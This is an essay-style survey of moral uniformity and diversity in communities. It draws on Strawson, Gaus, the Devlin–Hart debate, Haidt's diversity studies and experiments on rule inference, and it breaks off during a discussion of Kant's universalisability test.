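# Moral uniformity and moral diversity in a community, and the cost of shared principles that forbid too much

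## What moral diversity and shared principles are

Moral uniformity, or homogeneity, means that the members of a community hold and follow the same moral code. Moral diversity means that they differ in their moral values, judgments, ideals or conduct. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how much of each a community needs. Much of the dispute is about shared principles, the moral rules that members of a community expect one another to follow and blame one another for breaking. These rules let people predict how others will act, but they may also remove differences that a community depends on.

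A hypothetical town adopts five rules. Nobody may lie, break a promise, injure another person, take property without the owner's consent, or expose anyone to a risk they haven't accepted. The rules allow no exceptions. Life gets easier in obvious ways, since a spoken promise is now as reliable as a contract. But a doctor can no longer tell a frightened patient a comforting lie. A builder who wants to try a new kind of furnace must first get the agreement of every neighbour an explosion could reach. A clerk who promised to keep a secret has to keep it even after learning that it hides a fraud. Before the rules, some residents would have told the lie, tried the furnace without asking, or revealed the secret, and others would have refused. Now they all refuse, and someone might complain that this has made the town poorer and more complacent.

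That complaint runs together three claims:

- Firm rules that bind everyone reduce moral diversity.
- A community that loses moral diversity becomes less productive.
- A community that loses moral diversity makes slower moral progress: it takes longer to find and correct its moral mistakes.

Any of these three claims can be false while the others are true. The residents may have been honest and cautious already, so that the rules changed very little. Or output may depend on schooling, capital and trust, and the rules may raise trust. The town would then get richer while still treating its servants as badly as it did fifty years ago, because nobody is left to object. Someone who accepts all three claims could still favour the rules, because their benefits may outweigh the losses. A code is over-restrictive only if allowing some of the conduct it forbids would do more good than harm.

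### Four kinds of moral difference

Values are the standards a person judges by, and judgments are the verdicts they reach on particular acts. Ideals are pictures of a good life, and conduct is what people do. People can be alike in one of these respects and differ in the rest.

John Locke noticed in 1690 that everyone may accept the rule of keeping contracts but give different reasons for it. In his example, which opens the study *Same duties, different motives*, a Christian appeals to God, a follower of Hobbes to the public, and a pagan philosopher to virtue, so all three act the same way while holding different values.

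People who share values can also disagree on moral questions. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, argues that the abortion dispute would remain intractable even if both sides had the same values, because many opponents of abortion rights place the embryo in the category of beings with a soul, a category their adversaries don't have. People also sometimes act against their own moral judgments. *옳고 그름은 무엇일까… 객관적 도덕에 묻다* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper's review of a book on moral scepticism by the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan, gives the example of someone who thinks drunk driving is wrong but drives home drunk because the alternative is a nuisance.

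These distinctions matter for the town because rules affect conduct first. They may also change what people value or think, and whether they do could differ for each of the feared losses. The claim about productivity depends on differences in conduct, because somebody has to build the furnace. Moral progress requires at least somebody who thinks a rule is wrong, even if that person obeys it.

None of the four kinds of difference amounts to relativism, the view that moral truth varies between cultures. According to 김, Kagan holds that disagreement does not show that there is no moral truth, just as rival hypotheses do not show that there is no truth in science. Respecting other cultures means being slow to judge them, but it does not require approving every practice. Some disagreement also has causes that have little to do with truth. Wong, in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, points out that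 people often hold a belief because the people they identify with hold it, or because it protects their self-esteem, and that disagreement with such causes is compatible with a single correct answer. So a person can believe in one true morality and still want neighbours who disagree about it, and a relativist can be content in a culture where everyone thinks alike.

### What makes a code restrictive

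Codes can be more or less restrictive in four ways. The most obvious is the number of rules, which is probably also the least informative. A town with fifty rules about parking and weights and measures may leave its people freer than a town with one rule, that nobody may do anything that could upset a neighbour.

A rule's scope is whom it binds and how much of life it covers. "Binding on everyone" can mean very little. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, P. F. Strawson (1961) observes that even a rule for Samoan witch-doctors can be presented as a rule for all human beings, on the condition that they are witch-doctors in a society like Samoa's. He finds this manoeuvre futile. The town's rules are universal in a stronger sense, because they demand the same of the doctor, the builder and the clerk, whatever their work requires.

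The fewer exceptions a principle allows, the firmer it is. "Never break a promise" is firmer than "never break a promise unless keeping it would lead to someone's death". Firmness also depends on how people apply a principle, since they can follow the same wording strictly or with its purpose in mind. Strawson calls rigid adherence to the letter of the rules "moral formalism". He expects it to be most common in static, isolated societies, and expects disorientation to be greatest when radical change suddenly reaches them.

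Finally, a rule may forbid, require or permit. If a person has ten possible actions, forbidding one leaves nine, at least under natural liberty, the principle that whatever no rule forbids is permitted, while requiring one leaves only that one. The ban on lying allows the doctor to stay silent or change the subject, but a duty to tell patients everything would not. An explicit permission instead protects a person from other people's blame for choosing an option.

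By these measures the town's code is a mixed case. It has only five rules, all prohibitions, but they have no exceptions. The rule about risk is also very broad, because nearly every new activity puts somebody at slight risk.

### Rules that a society needs and ideals that may conflict

Strawson's essay is mainly about a different division, between social morality and what he calls the region of the ethical. The ethical region contains ideals of life, such as devotion to duty, personal honour, ascetic retreat, action and power, refined luxury, and simple human solidarity. One person may be drawn to several of these in a single day. No one can live by all of them, but a person can consistently want others to live by the rest. Strawson doubts that anyone could combine these ideals into one without spoiling them. His example is the failed attempt at sympathy between Bertrand Russell and D. H.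 Lawrence. A spectator may say that each man is right, and may want both attitudes to exist, in conflict.

No community can exist unless its members fairly regularly meet certain expectations, and social morality in its minimal form is whatever set of rules secures this, a kind of public convenience. Strawson thinks this account is useful but incomplete. A slave who gains nothing from the rules and has no part in enforcing them may be obliged to obey, but scarcely morally obliged. A demand on someone is moral only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in that person's interest, and if people in general acknowledge some of the demands on themselves as real obligations. He argues from this that almost any moral system will include some duty of mutual aid, some duty not to injure, some degree of honesty, and justice in the abstract sense that nobody may press a claim while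 refusing the matching claim of others. The detailed rules can vary a great deal, and some may apply only within a particular group, such as the Spartans.

People could follow a shared code that stayed within that list and still pursue very different lives. The town's bans on lying and injury seem to stay within it, although Strawson's list includes honesty only "in some form and in some degree", which is far weaker than a ban without exceptions. The rule about risk goes beyond the list, heavily restricting anyone whose ideal is action or invention while barely affecting the contemplative.

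Strawson admits that the boundary between ethical ideals and morality is not sharp. An obligation can conflict with an ideal, and a military caste's code expresses an ideal of honour that its members also follow as a morality. Sometimes people try to make a whole nation's moral climate reflect one ideal, such as religious devotion, solidarity or military honour. Strawson predicts that such a state will suffer stresses that a liberal society avoids, but his only support for this is the natural variety of human ideals. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and its Implications for Central Themes*, call his account of morality barely known, and argue that its distinction between ethics and morality gives content to his far more famous account of moral responsibility.

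His reason for wanting diversity also differs from those in the complaint about the town. He thinks any loss of variety among ideals would impoverish the human scene, and he explicitly declines to argue that a liberal society gives the truth about life its best chance, because he does not believe there is such a truth. A reader could therefore reject the claims about productivity and moral progress and still regret what the town has lost.

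### How many moral perspectives there could be

Strawson locates most of the variety in ideals. Gaus finds it in every part of moral thinking. He writes partly against the suspicion that wanting moral diversity is incoherent, and he begins by taking apart what he calls a moral perspective, the equipment with which a person reaches moral judgments. It has six elements:

1. standards, meaning the person's values, principles and settled judgments;
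2. a method for arriving at these standards and revising them;
3. categories, which sort the natural and social world and pick out the features that matter morally;
4. the options that the person sees in a given situation;
5. predictive models, which estimate what social world each option would produce;
6. a function that applies the standards, categories, options and predictions to rank those worlds, and which may be no more than an intuition.

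Two residents of the town could agree that avoidable deaths are bad and still argue about the furnace. One might see it as a danger to the neighbours and the other as protection against the cold. Perhaps only one of them has thought of building it outside the walls instead of simply allowing or banning it. They may also expect different numbers of explosions.

Gaus then supposes that there are ten reasonable positions on each of the six elements and that every combination of them is reasonable, which gives 10⁶, or 1,000,000, reasonable perspectives. If everyone agrees completely on standards, five elements remain free and the total is still 100,000. Leaving out the method as well reduces it to 10,000. Gaus is arguing against followers of John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, who hoped that reasonable views of justice would form a small family.

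Ten positions on each element is a supposition, and the figures depend heavily on it. With two positions on each, there would be 64 perspectives, or 32 among people who share their standards. The assumption that every combination is reasonable is harder to defend, since Gaus himself holds that the best predictive model depends on how a person categorises the world. Someone who sees a problem as one of exchange will use economics, while someone who sees domination may prefer sociology. If each set of categories suited only two of the ten models, there would be 200,000 perspectives rather than a million. There can also be far fewer verdicts than perspectives, since people can only answer yes or no on whether the builder may light the furnace.

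So the count is best read as an illustration of how quickly differences multiply. Still, it makes it hard to believe that people who agree on values would also agree in their judgments. Gaus adds that the count does not rule out consensus on basic rules, and the town is an example of such consensus. Its five rules settle some of the residents' standards and leave them free to argue about what counts as a lie, an injury or an acceptable risk. This is some evidence against the claim that firm rules reduce moral diversity, or at least diversity of judgment.

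### How deep the differences go

A count also doesn't show whether the differences are serious. In *The Diversity of Morals*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2025) asks how wide and how deep moral diversity is, given the variety in history and in the anthropological record. According to Suikkanen's (2026) review, also titled *The Diversity of Morals*, Lukes starts from philosophers' tendency to believe in a single correct morality and in certain universal virtues and institutions that reflect it. Social scientists more often assume that there are many moralities.

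To some extent the two groups are answering different questions. Lukes notes in *Moral* that the word has two opposites. As the opposite of "immoral" it expresses approval, and as the opposite of "amoral" it distinguishes one part of social life from the rest. An anthropologist can record a people's morality in the second sense without endorsing it in the first. The ethnographic record therefore cannot refute the idea of one correct morality, though it can show that some philosophers have mistaken the outlook of their own time and class for everyone's.

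People still disagree about how much human beings share. Badger, in *The Diversity of Morals by Steven Lukes*, contrasts two of the book's protagonists. David Hume thought that nature equips all people for compassion. Johann Gottfried Herder thought that "thick" local traditions give life its meaning and that fellow feeling for humanity at large is thin by comparison. Lukes tries to reconcile these views by arguing that a thick culture is comfortable, especially for those with power in it, but that its members must eventually deal with outsiders and need some sense of common humanity to do so. He traces this sense to the Axial Age, roughly 800 to 200 BCE, when teachers in India, China and Greece began to speak of human beings in general. Badger thinks the period is defined suspiciously loosely and notes that followers of universal creeds have spent much of their history at war with one another.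 He concludes that Lukes does not reconcile the two views.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a difference deep. Some count disputes about ultimate standards as deep and disputes about facts as shallow. Gaus does not rely on this distinction, because a person's beliefs about the facts may rest on religious or metaphysical commitments as basic as any value.

If Hume is nearer the truth, the town's five rules mostly state what the residents already felt, so they give up little. If Herder is, a code that demands little enough for everyone to accept leaves out most of what the residents live by, and a more demanding code has to override somebody's tradition.

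## What shared moral rules do, and what disagreement costs

A resident may still be better off living under a shared moral code that overrides their own tradition. The case for moral uniformity rests on goods that people can only produce together, and only if they know what to expect of one another. For example, one clerk can't make a town a place where people safely confide in one another just by keeping secrets.

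### Two games about conscience

Gaus argues that justice depends on what other people do. Many people instead picture a moral person as someone who works out what everyone ought to do and does it regardless of what others do. Gaus cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who compares morality in this respect to brushing one's teeth, which works even if nobody else does it. He accepts the comparison for some personal virtues, such as courage, but uses two games to explain why he rejects it for justice.

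Alf and Betty disagree about what justice requires, and each can act on either Alf's view or Betty's. The table ranks the four possible results for each of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Result | Go Your Own Way: Alf | Go Your Own Way: Betty | Reconciliation: Alf | Reconciliation: Betty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow Alf's view | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Each follows their own view | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
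| Each follows the other's view | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both follow Betty's view | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the Go Your Own Way Game, Alf most wants both himself and Betty to do what he thinks right. His second choice is to do it alone, and his third is for only Betty to do it. His outcomes are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If Betty acts on his view, he gets 4 by acting on it too and 2 by acting on hers. If she acts on her own view, he gets 3 by acting on his and 1 by acting on hers. He therefore does better by acting on his own view whatever she does, and the same is true of Betty. Each ends up with 3, which looks tolerable because no other outcome is better for one of them without being worse for the other. But the ranks don't reflect that each now lives beside someone who, in their view, keeps acting unjustly.

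In the Reconciliation Game, Alf and Betty each favor a different rule that they might share, and both believe that justice is largely a relation between people, which neither can bring about alone. Alf likes his own rule best, but he would rather they both follow Betty's than follow different rules. If both follow Alf's rule, Alf's payoff would drop from 4 to 1 by switching and Betty's would drop from 3 to 2, so neither switches. The same holds with the names reversed if both follow Betty's rule, so both arrangements are stable. If each follows their own rule, either can go from 2 to 3 by joining the other, so that arrangement is unstable.

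The two games differ only in how each player ranks the result in which both follow the other person's view. That result rises from last to second, and the other three keep their order. A rise to third would not change Alf's choice when Betty acts on her own view, because he would still get 3 by acting on his and only 2 by joining her. He will join her only if he prefers sharing a rule he thinks second-rate to acting separately on the one he thinks best.

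According to Gaus, whether he does depends on how much he values just relations compared with acting on his own judgment, and on how far the other rule is from his own. Two residents who disagree about whether a promise made under pressure is binding could easily settle on either answer. If they disagree about whether a master may beat a servant, their views may be too far apart for them to settle on a shared rule.

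The ranks also expose a weakness in this argument for uniformity. If Alf has the Reconciliation ranks and Betty has the Go Your Own Way ranks, Betty follows her own view whatever Alf does. Alf's best reply is to join her, so the only stable result is that both follow Betty's rule. People who are willing to compromise will end up living by the rules of people who aren't, whether or not those rules are better.

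Gaus traces the idea to the social contract tradition. Immanuel Kant thought that even good-natured and righteous people would live without justice if each did what seemed right to them, because nobody could judge between them when they disagreed about their rights. In Locke's version, people give up private judgment and let the community act as umpire through settled rules, although they may take it back if the rules become too unjust. Kant's conclusion sounds paradoxical, and it follows only if one purpose of justice is to settle disputes. Someone who thinks that justice is purely a quality of a person's own acts will deny this. Gaus grants that such a view is intelligible but replies that people who hold it can't use justice as a basis for cooperation. This shows that the view is inconvenient, but not that it is false.

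This argument requires less uniformity than it may seem to. Alf and Betty need to follow the same rule and think it worth sharing, but one of them still believes it is the wrong rule. The two-player example doesn't show whether thousands of people with different views would converge on one rule.

### Punishing people who see no wrong

People who think an act is wrong usually want someone punished for it. John Stuart Mill held that part of what "wrong" means is that the offender should be punished, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. In a morally divided community, this desire to punish makes disagreement harmful.

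Suppose that, before the town has its code, a builder lights a furnace, and a neighbour who thinks this reckless tells everyone not to hire him. The builder believes that the risk was trivial and his own to take. He sees the boycott as an attack on his living rather than a penalty, so he refuses to mend the neighbour's roof, which the neighbour counts as a second offence. Neither thinks they have done anything wrong, and each has good evidence that the other is vicious. Gaus calls this a game of moralistic aggression and identifies it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

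He cites research, including experiments on social punishment, indicating that people tend to retaliate when they are punished for acts they don't consider wrong. He gives no figures for how often this happens. It is hard to say how well such results apply to neighbours, who have many more chances to retaliate than players in an experiment but also more reasons to make peace.

A shared rule changes what punishment means to the person punished. If the builder accepts the rule about risk, he knows what the boycott is for, may feel guilty, and can end it by apologising. Blame then supports cooperation, but Gaus argues that this requires people to endorse the rule morally as well as obey it. If Betty follows Alf's rule only because it benefits her, she won't hold herself accountable when she breaks it.

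Kogelmann and Wallace (2018), in *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility*, argue that moral disagreement can also create trust. They consider strangers who will show one another good will only if they expect it in return. Each stranger values mutual good will at 4, taking advantage of another's good will at 3, mutual ill will at 2 and being taken advantage of at 1. Mutual good will and mutual ill will are both stable, but a slight doubt can lead people to mutual ill will. Promises don't help, because someone with bad intentions would make them too.

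A person can show good will by giving something up. If the ranks were measured amounts, a well-meaning person who convinced the other would get 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3, while a person with bad intentions would get 3 instead of 2, a gain of only 1. An act that meant giving up 2 would therefore be worth it only for the well-meaning person, so others could trust it as a sign of good will. Kogelmann and Wallace think blaming people who disagree with you is often such an act. In their example, a man called Dupree condemns his community for the honour killing of a woman he did not know, and his neighbours turn on him. Since he had nothing to gain by speaking up, they have reason to think he cares about what is right and wishes them no harm.

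The inference is weaker when the person who complains would profit from the change. It also requires a different kind of uniformity, since people have to agree on how to express blame even though they disagree about when to. In many Arab cultures, pointing the sole of your shoe at a wrongdoer is a sign of indignation, but it will only puzzle a bystander who doesn't know the gesture.

This does show that silence has a downside too. But Dupree's blame is credible only because his neighbours make him suffer for it, so the mechanism needs some of the same hostility that makes disagreement harmful. In a town that took disagreement calmly, blame would again carry no penalty and would prove nothing. Kogelmann and Wallace also accept that some people read moral disagreement as ill will. They regard this as a mistake, but any estimate of the harm disagreement does has to include the people who make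 it.

### Devlin, Hart and the survival of society

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, thought that a society without a common morality risked much worse than feuds. He was responding to a report of September 1957, in which a committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop treating private homosexual acts between consenting adults as a crime. The committee based its recommendation on the principle that it is not the law's duty "to concern itself with immorality as such", as *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990) recounts.

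Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a society consists of shared ideas as well as people, including ideas about how its members should behave. If the common morality loosens too far, the members drift apart. He argued that a society may use the law to protect whatever it needs to exist, as it does when it punishes treason, so in principle no area of private morality is beyond the law. He still wanted as much toleration as the society could survive, and thought the law should step in only where ordinary people felt real indignation or disgust.

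Hart (1963) gave the best-known reply to Devlin in *Law, liberty and morality*. He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as restraints on violence and theft, but denied that this supports protecting its whole current moral code. If Devlin meant that departures from accepted sexual morality cause societies to collapse, he was making an empirical claim, for which he offered no evidence. He might have meant instead that a society is identical to its morality at a given time. Any moral change would then destroy the society by definition, but "destroy" would no longer imply collapse, because people can change their minds about divorce and keep their courts, language and families.

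When Devlin published a revised version of the lecture in 1965, he answered that he had claimed that deviation, like subversion, can threaten society, and never that every deviation does. The law therefore can't rule out acting against deviation. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't help anyone decide which deviations to worry about, because almost any human practice can do serious harm in some circumstances.

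Thomas's *Social solidarity and the enforcement of morality revisited* describes Hart's 1967 return to the problem as the last volley of the debate. Hart turned from Devlin's legal writings to sociology, and chiefly to Émile Durkheim, whom he found clear, brief and directly concerned with the criminal enforcement of morality. Durkheim had traced social solidarity both to people's similarity and to a division of labour in which they need one another because they differ. Hart asked what evidence could confirm Devlin's claim. When a common morality weakens, he reasoned, people might lose self-restraint generally, or several moralities might come to exist side by side. Evidence that the first outcome is dangerous would not show that the second is.

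England and Wales legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in the same year, and their society did not fall apart. That is evidence against the particular fear, but it is weaker evidence against the general claim than it seems. Public opinion changed along with the law, so people may have replaced one common sexual morality with another and never lacked one. Bassham (2012), in *Legislating Morality*, looks back over five decades and finds that the law has changed vastly but the central question is still in dispute. Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, connects that question with a recent revival of legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality is itself a reason to make it a crime.

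Some of Devlin's allies don't need the prediction of collapse. As *Enforcing a Shared Morality* explains, Hart distinguished the "disintegration thesis" from a "conservative thesis", which holds that a majority may defend its moral environment from change because it values that environment. This thesis predicts nothing, so evidence about collapse can't refute it. Another problem is that it would equally protect a majority that valued the way its town had always treated its servants.

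Only Devlin's claim that people can't live together without some common restraints survives, then, and Hart also accepted it. Even a much larger common morality would not need the criminal law to enforce it, because people can enforce it by blaming those who violate it.

### Whom people want near them

Moral differences might keep people apart even if they don't cause a community to collapse. Durkheim called the breakdown of a society's moral order "anomie", and thought it made people lose their sense of purpose and suicide rise. Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2001), in *Differentiating diversities*, call moral diversity a fraternal twin of anomie. They define it as a state in which a substantial share of a group's members, perhaps 20 per cent, do not value the moral goods that the community values most. They predicted that people would want less moral diversity than demographic diversity, such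 as differences of race, sex and national origin.

They tested this on students at the University of Virginia. In the first study, 32 members of a male fraternity rated how much variety they wanted on 17 matters in the university, in a small seminar and in a roommate, on a scale from 0 (everyone like me) to 9. Across the three settings, their ratings averaged 6.03 for social class, ethnicity and religion, and 4.90 for views on gun control, the environment and affirmative action. In the second, 39 students from outside the fraternities and sororities answered nearly the same questions, and the averages were 6.15 and 4.56.

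The third study avoided the word "diversity". Haidt and colleagues randomly assigned 248 students to imagine choosing either a coursework partner or a date, and asked how each of 15 facts about a stranger would affect their interest. For coursework partners, differences in race, religion and class had almost no effect on average, while opposite views on abortion, gay rights or party politics reduced students' interest.

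Haidt and colleagues report no standardised effect sizes, but partial eta squared can be calculated from their test statistics. It is the variation associated with the kind of difference, moral or demographic, divided by the sum of that variation and the error variation. Its value is about 0.34 in the first study, 0.40 in the second and 0.25 in the third. These are large effects by the usual conventions, although studies in which each person rates everything tend to produce large values.

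Some details complicate the result. Students in the third study liked the idea of dating someone rich, which counted in favour of demographic diversity. Without social class, the effect falls to about 0.12. Race also mattered a great deal for dating. Among the white students, 58 per cent said that learning a potential date was black would make them more reluctant. In the second study, Haidt and colleagues' index of demographic diversity left out ethnicity and included musical taste and athletics, because a statistical procedure had grouped the items that way. The separate items still show the predicted order.

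One of the studies' findings supports moral diversity. Both groups of students wanted the most variety in a seminar, although Haidt and colleagues had expected them to want the most in the university at large, where contact was least close. The fraternity members rated variety of views on abortion 6.16 for a seminar and 4.66 for a roommate. They apparently saw some value in moral disagreement in class discussions, and less in disagreement with a roommate.

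When the fraternity members judged 43 imaginary applicants, the applicants' political opinions made little difference on average because the members' opposing preferences cancelled out. Members on both sides of the gun control debate wanted applicants who shared their view. A morally uniform group can form in this way without anyone deciding to create one.

In all three studies, people at one American university about 25 years ago said how much contact they would want in imagined situations. Haidt and colleagues also cite some evidence about behaviour, a 1966 experiment by Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei in which people more often chose to take a coffee break with someone who shared their beliefs than with someone who shared only their race. None of this measures how well a mixed group does its work. Studies of value differences within teams are better evidence for that. Haidt and colleagues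 say that they have not shown moral diversity to be bad, and that contact with it might be good for students who don't want it.

### Whether one can coherently want moral diversity

Haidt and colleagues also make a philosophical argument that doesn't depend on their data. Most philosophers who define morality say that moral rules apply to everyone. A person who values gender equality but thinks others need not value it treats it as a personal taste. If they think only people in their own culture need to value it, they treat it as a convention. Treating it as a moral good means thinking everyone should value it. So the statement "I value tolerance, but I would prefer to live in a world where many people do not" is either incoherent or makes tolerance trivial.

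The argument concerns what people think is binding on everyone, which includes the town's five rules. It doesn't count against Strawson's wish for a variety of ideals, because ideals need not bind everyone.

Gaus replies that people can make better moral judgments when others see things differently. Someone who categorizes the world differently may notice an option that everyone else has overlooked. Anyone who admits that they could be wrong can coherently want such people around. Suppose a resident is 90 per cent sure of each of ten independent moral convictions. She should expect one to be mistaken, and her chance of being right about all ten is about 35 per cent. She doesn't know which is mistaken, so she has a reason to want critics of all of them, even though she thinks each critic is probably wrong.

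The statement about tolerance therefore combines two different wishes. One is that other people should be wrong about tolerance, which is a strange thing for its defenders to want. The other is to live among people who might correct one's mistakes, knowing that some of them will be wrong about tolerance. Someone with the second wish still believes that everyone ought to be tolerant, but she thinks universal agreement is not worth having if it leaves her unable to find out that she was wrong.

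This answer works better for some kinds of moral difference than for others. Gaus's clearest cases involve people who agree on what a good result would be but sort their options differently or predict different consequences. Haidt and colleagues define moral diversity as disagreement about the goods themselves. If Betty values something that Alf thinks worthless, her discoveries may not help him, though her objections might still make him reconsider. The town could also welcome a resident who argues that fraud is harmless while still wanting no one to commit it.

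In a footnote, Haidt and colleagues consider a similar defence by the philosopher Amélie Rorty, who thought that a healthy society needs moral diversity so that people challenge one another's ideas. They answer that she mostly describes a division of labour, in which Socratic questioners, Aristotelians who strive for excellence and strict Kantians use different methods. This answer seems to concede a lot, because people who use different methods will often reach different verdicts, and the incoherence argument was supposed to show that nobody can want such differences.

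### Shared morality as a meeting point

Some defenders of shared morality ask which judgments people would settle on if they were trying to agree. A 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, borrows the idea of a Schelling point from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in Paris, and who know they can't contact each other, may both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it. If ten strangers have to join them, the tower becomes an even safer guess. Greater confidence makes more people willing to go, which raises everyone's confidence further.

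The essay applies the same reasoning to moral questions, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", by considering which answer would be most common in a population whose members were all trying to give the most common answer. In the essay's main case, the population contains every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history, but they all know that a civilisation must survive and grow in order to exist. They can argue briefly that stealing is bad because complex plans need stable control of resources and constant defence against theft is wasteful, while arguments that stealing is good are contrived. Any member can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they would all answer "bad".

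The claim concerns only which answer beings would converge on, not whether stealing is bad or whether most beings refrain from it. "Bad" here means only that theft counts against a plan, other things being equal. So the method might yield a modest list of considerations against lying, stealing and killing, close to what Strawson thought almost any moral system would contain, but it does not support the town's refusal to allow exceptions. The essay also argues that beings would agree to let populations keep their own notions of goodness.

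One commenter objected that he constantly terminates AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back the resources he gave them. He argued that a civilisation of agents under a single central intelligence might do the same to its members, and either approve of "stealing" or never think about it. The essay's author replied by asking which step of the argument fails, and whether something that its owner interrupts so often is a separate agent at all. This may defend the definition, but it does not answer the commenter's main point that theft seems an important moral topic only to beings somewhat like humans.

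Another reader argued that the answer depends on who is in the population. When he posed the Paris puzzle as a prompt, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and the square of Notre-Dame in French. The essay proposes to reduce this dependence by asking which populations the members would consider, averaging these, and repeating the process. A third commenter feared that the repetition would end with beings who take only themselves into account. The author thinks that civilisations of such beings would grow less well than others. This is plausible, but it does not prove that the process ends anywhere useful.

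The essay itself describes a difficulty that may be more serious. Suppose 10 per cent of a population would call a practice good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason that is hard to follow. Someone who could follow only the simple reasons would guess "bad", even though 80 per cent would call the practice good. The town's residents could make the same mistake about the furnace, because "never put a neighbour at risk" is much easier to agree on than a rule about which risks are worth taking.

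## How firm universal rules narrow conduct, and when they forbid too much

A rule that is easy to agree on can still forbid a lot. For example, a builder who took "Never put a neighbour at risk" literally could hardly light a match, because even that carries a small risk of fire. How much a moral code restricts what people do also depends on what they may do when no rule covers their case.

If a town's code lists five of 100 trades, residents can choose from 95 when the code forbids the listed trades and natural liberty leaves the rest open, but from only five when it permits the listed trades and forbids the rest. Philosophers call the principle that people may do only what some rule permits "residual prohibition". Cuba has tried both arrangements, with lists of almost the same length. Until 2021 its government listed 127 private occupations that people could take up. It then switched to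 a list of 124 activities that it closed to them wholly or in part, and by its own count more than 2,000 became open. These were economic regulations, but the same arithmetic applies to moral rules.

A single requirement can restrict conduct just as much if it covers enough of life. "Everyone must follow their parents' trade" settles most of a person's working life. Some prohibitions are as restrictive, such as the town's rule about risk, which gives every affected neighbour a veto. If a builder must ask 50 neighbours, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is about 8 per cent. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the view of some of his colleagues made everyone's right to do anything depend on nobody else opposing it. Gaus and Nichols cite his remark in their discussion of natural liberty in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017).

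Other rules increase variety. A resident whose neighbours hate his religion may be able to practise it only because they aren't allowed to beat him. The ban on injury gives him many more options than it takes from them. Without shared rules, many people would do only what their strongest neighbours tolerated, and those who blame such rules for a lack of diversity tend to overlook this.

### What people infer when no rule applies

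Codes rarely specify whether natural liberty or residual prohibition covers cases outside their rules, so people have to guess. Gaus and Nichols studied how they guess by teaching volunteers an unfamiliar set of rules and then asking about a case the rules left out. In one story, mice on a farm have rules about which barns they may enter, and the volunteers judge whether a mouse may enter a barn that no rule mentions.

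People who had learned only prohibitions tended to infer that the mouse was free to go in. Those who had learned only permissions tended to infer that it was not, although their answers did not differ significantly from chance in the first two experiments, which had 114 and 49 volunteers. In a later experiment with 93 volunteers, people who had learned both kinds of rule answered more like the prohibition group (t = 2.05, where t is the difference between two groups relative to its sampling error) than the permission group (t = 6.98). Gaus and Nichols take this as some sign that people treat natural liberty as the default.

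Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the barn experiment with 80 adults and found a much clearer effect. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), adults who had learned two prohibitions rated visiting the unmentioned barn 5.74 on average, while those who had learned two permissions rated it 1.93. Another 40 adults learned that mice must visit two of the barns. They rated visiting the unmentioned barn 4.02 on average, not reliably above the midpoint, though they tended to deny that the rules forbade it.

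Children aged four to six were stricter about requirements. Only 10 of the 33 who had learned two requirements thought the mouse could enter the other barn, compared with 25 of the 35 who had learned two prohibitions. These are early results, from 103 of a planned 120 children. Stegall and colleagues suspect that adults in societies with strict norms might answer more like the children did.

This is probably because people assume that a teacher knows the rules and chooses helpful examples. If the green barn were off limits, a good teacher would have mentioned it. But that is an inference about what a teacher means, and it doesn't show that morality leaves people free by default. Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, deny that the experiments support that conclusion. They also reject a thought experiment by the philosopher Stanley Benn that Gaus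 relies on. They think it shows at most that there is a presumption in favour of liberty when liberty is the only moral concern in a case, and that any other concern would have the same presumption if it were the only one.

Their objection is a good one against anyone who wants to derive natural liberty from the experiments, but it doesn't affect the more modest finding that how people learn a code can change what they feel free to try. Children who learn the town's code as a list of things good people do may end up more restricted than children who learn it as a list of things to avoid, even if the lists are compatible. But stories about mice are weak evidence for how a real upbringing works. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, also found that people are less inclined to infer liberty when the act might do harm, so the builder could not count on that inference for his furnace.

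Written rules may also allow an act that unwritten ones forbid, so counting the rules in a rulebook can miss one that people care about. In a cricket match in 1981, New Zealand needed to hit the last ball over the boundary without a bounce to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told his brother, the bowler, to roll the ball along the ground, which made such a hit impossible. Officials held that the rules allowed it, but the public was so angry that the Australian prime minister became involved.

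### Kant's test and the doctor

Universal rules have a reputation for making everyone behave alike, partly because of Kant's test for whether an act is permissible. Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that they could also will as a universal law. Rawls, in his lectures on Kant, reconstructed the test as four steps:

1. State the maxim, including the act, the circumstances, the purpose and any exceptions.
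2. Put "everyone" in place of "I".
3. Imagine the result as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances always acts this way.
4. Add that law to the existing laws of nature and work out what society would be like once the effects had settled.

A maxim passes Kant's test if a person could still sensibly act on it in a society where everyone did, and could also want to live there. One maxim that fails is to borrow money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would know and would stop lending. On Korsgaard's "practical contradiction" reading of Kant, the maxim fails because the false promise would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose.

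"I shall become a doctor" seems to fail Kant's test, because if everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food. Even playing tennis at ten on Sundays would be wrong, because the court could not hold everyone. If this objection is right, Kant's test forbids every occupation and most hobbies, and a community that adopted it would permit its members to do almost nothing.

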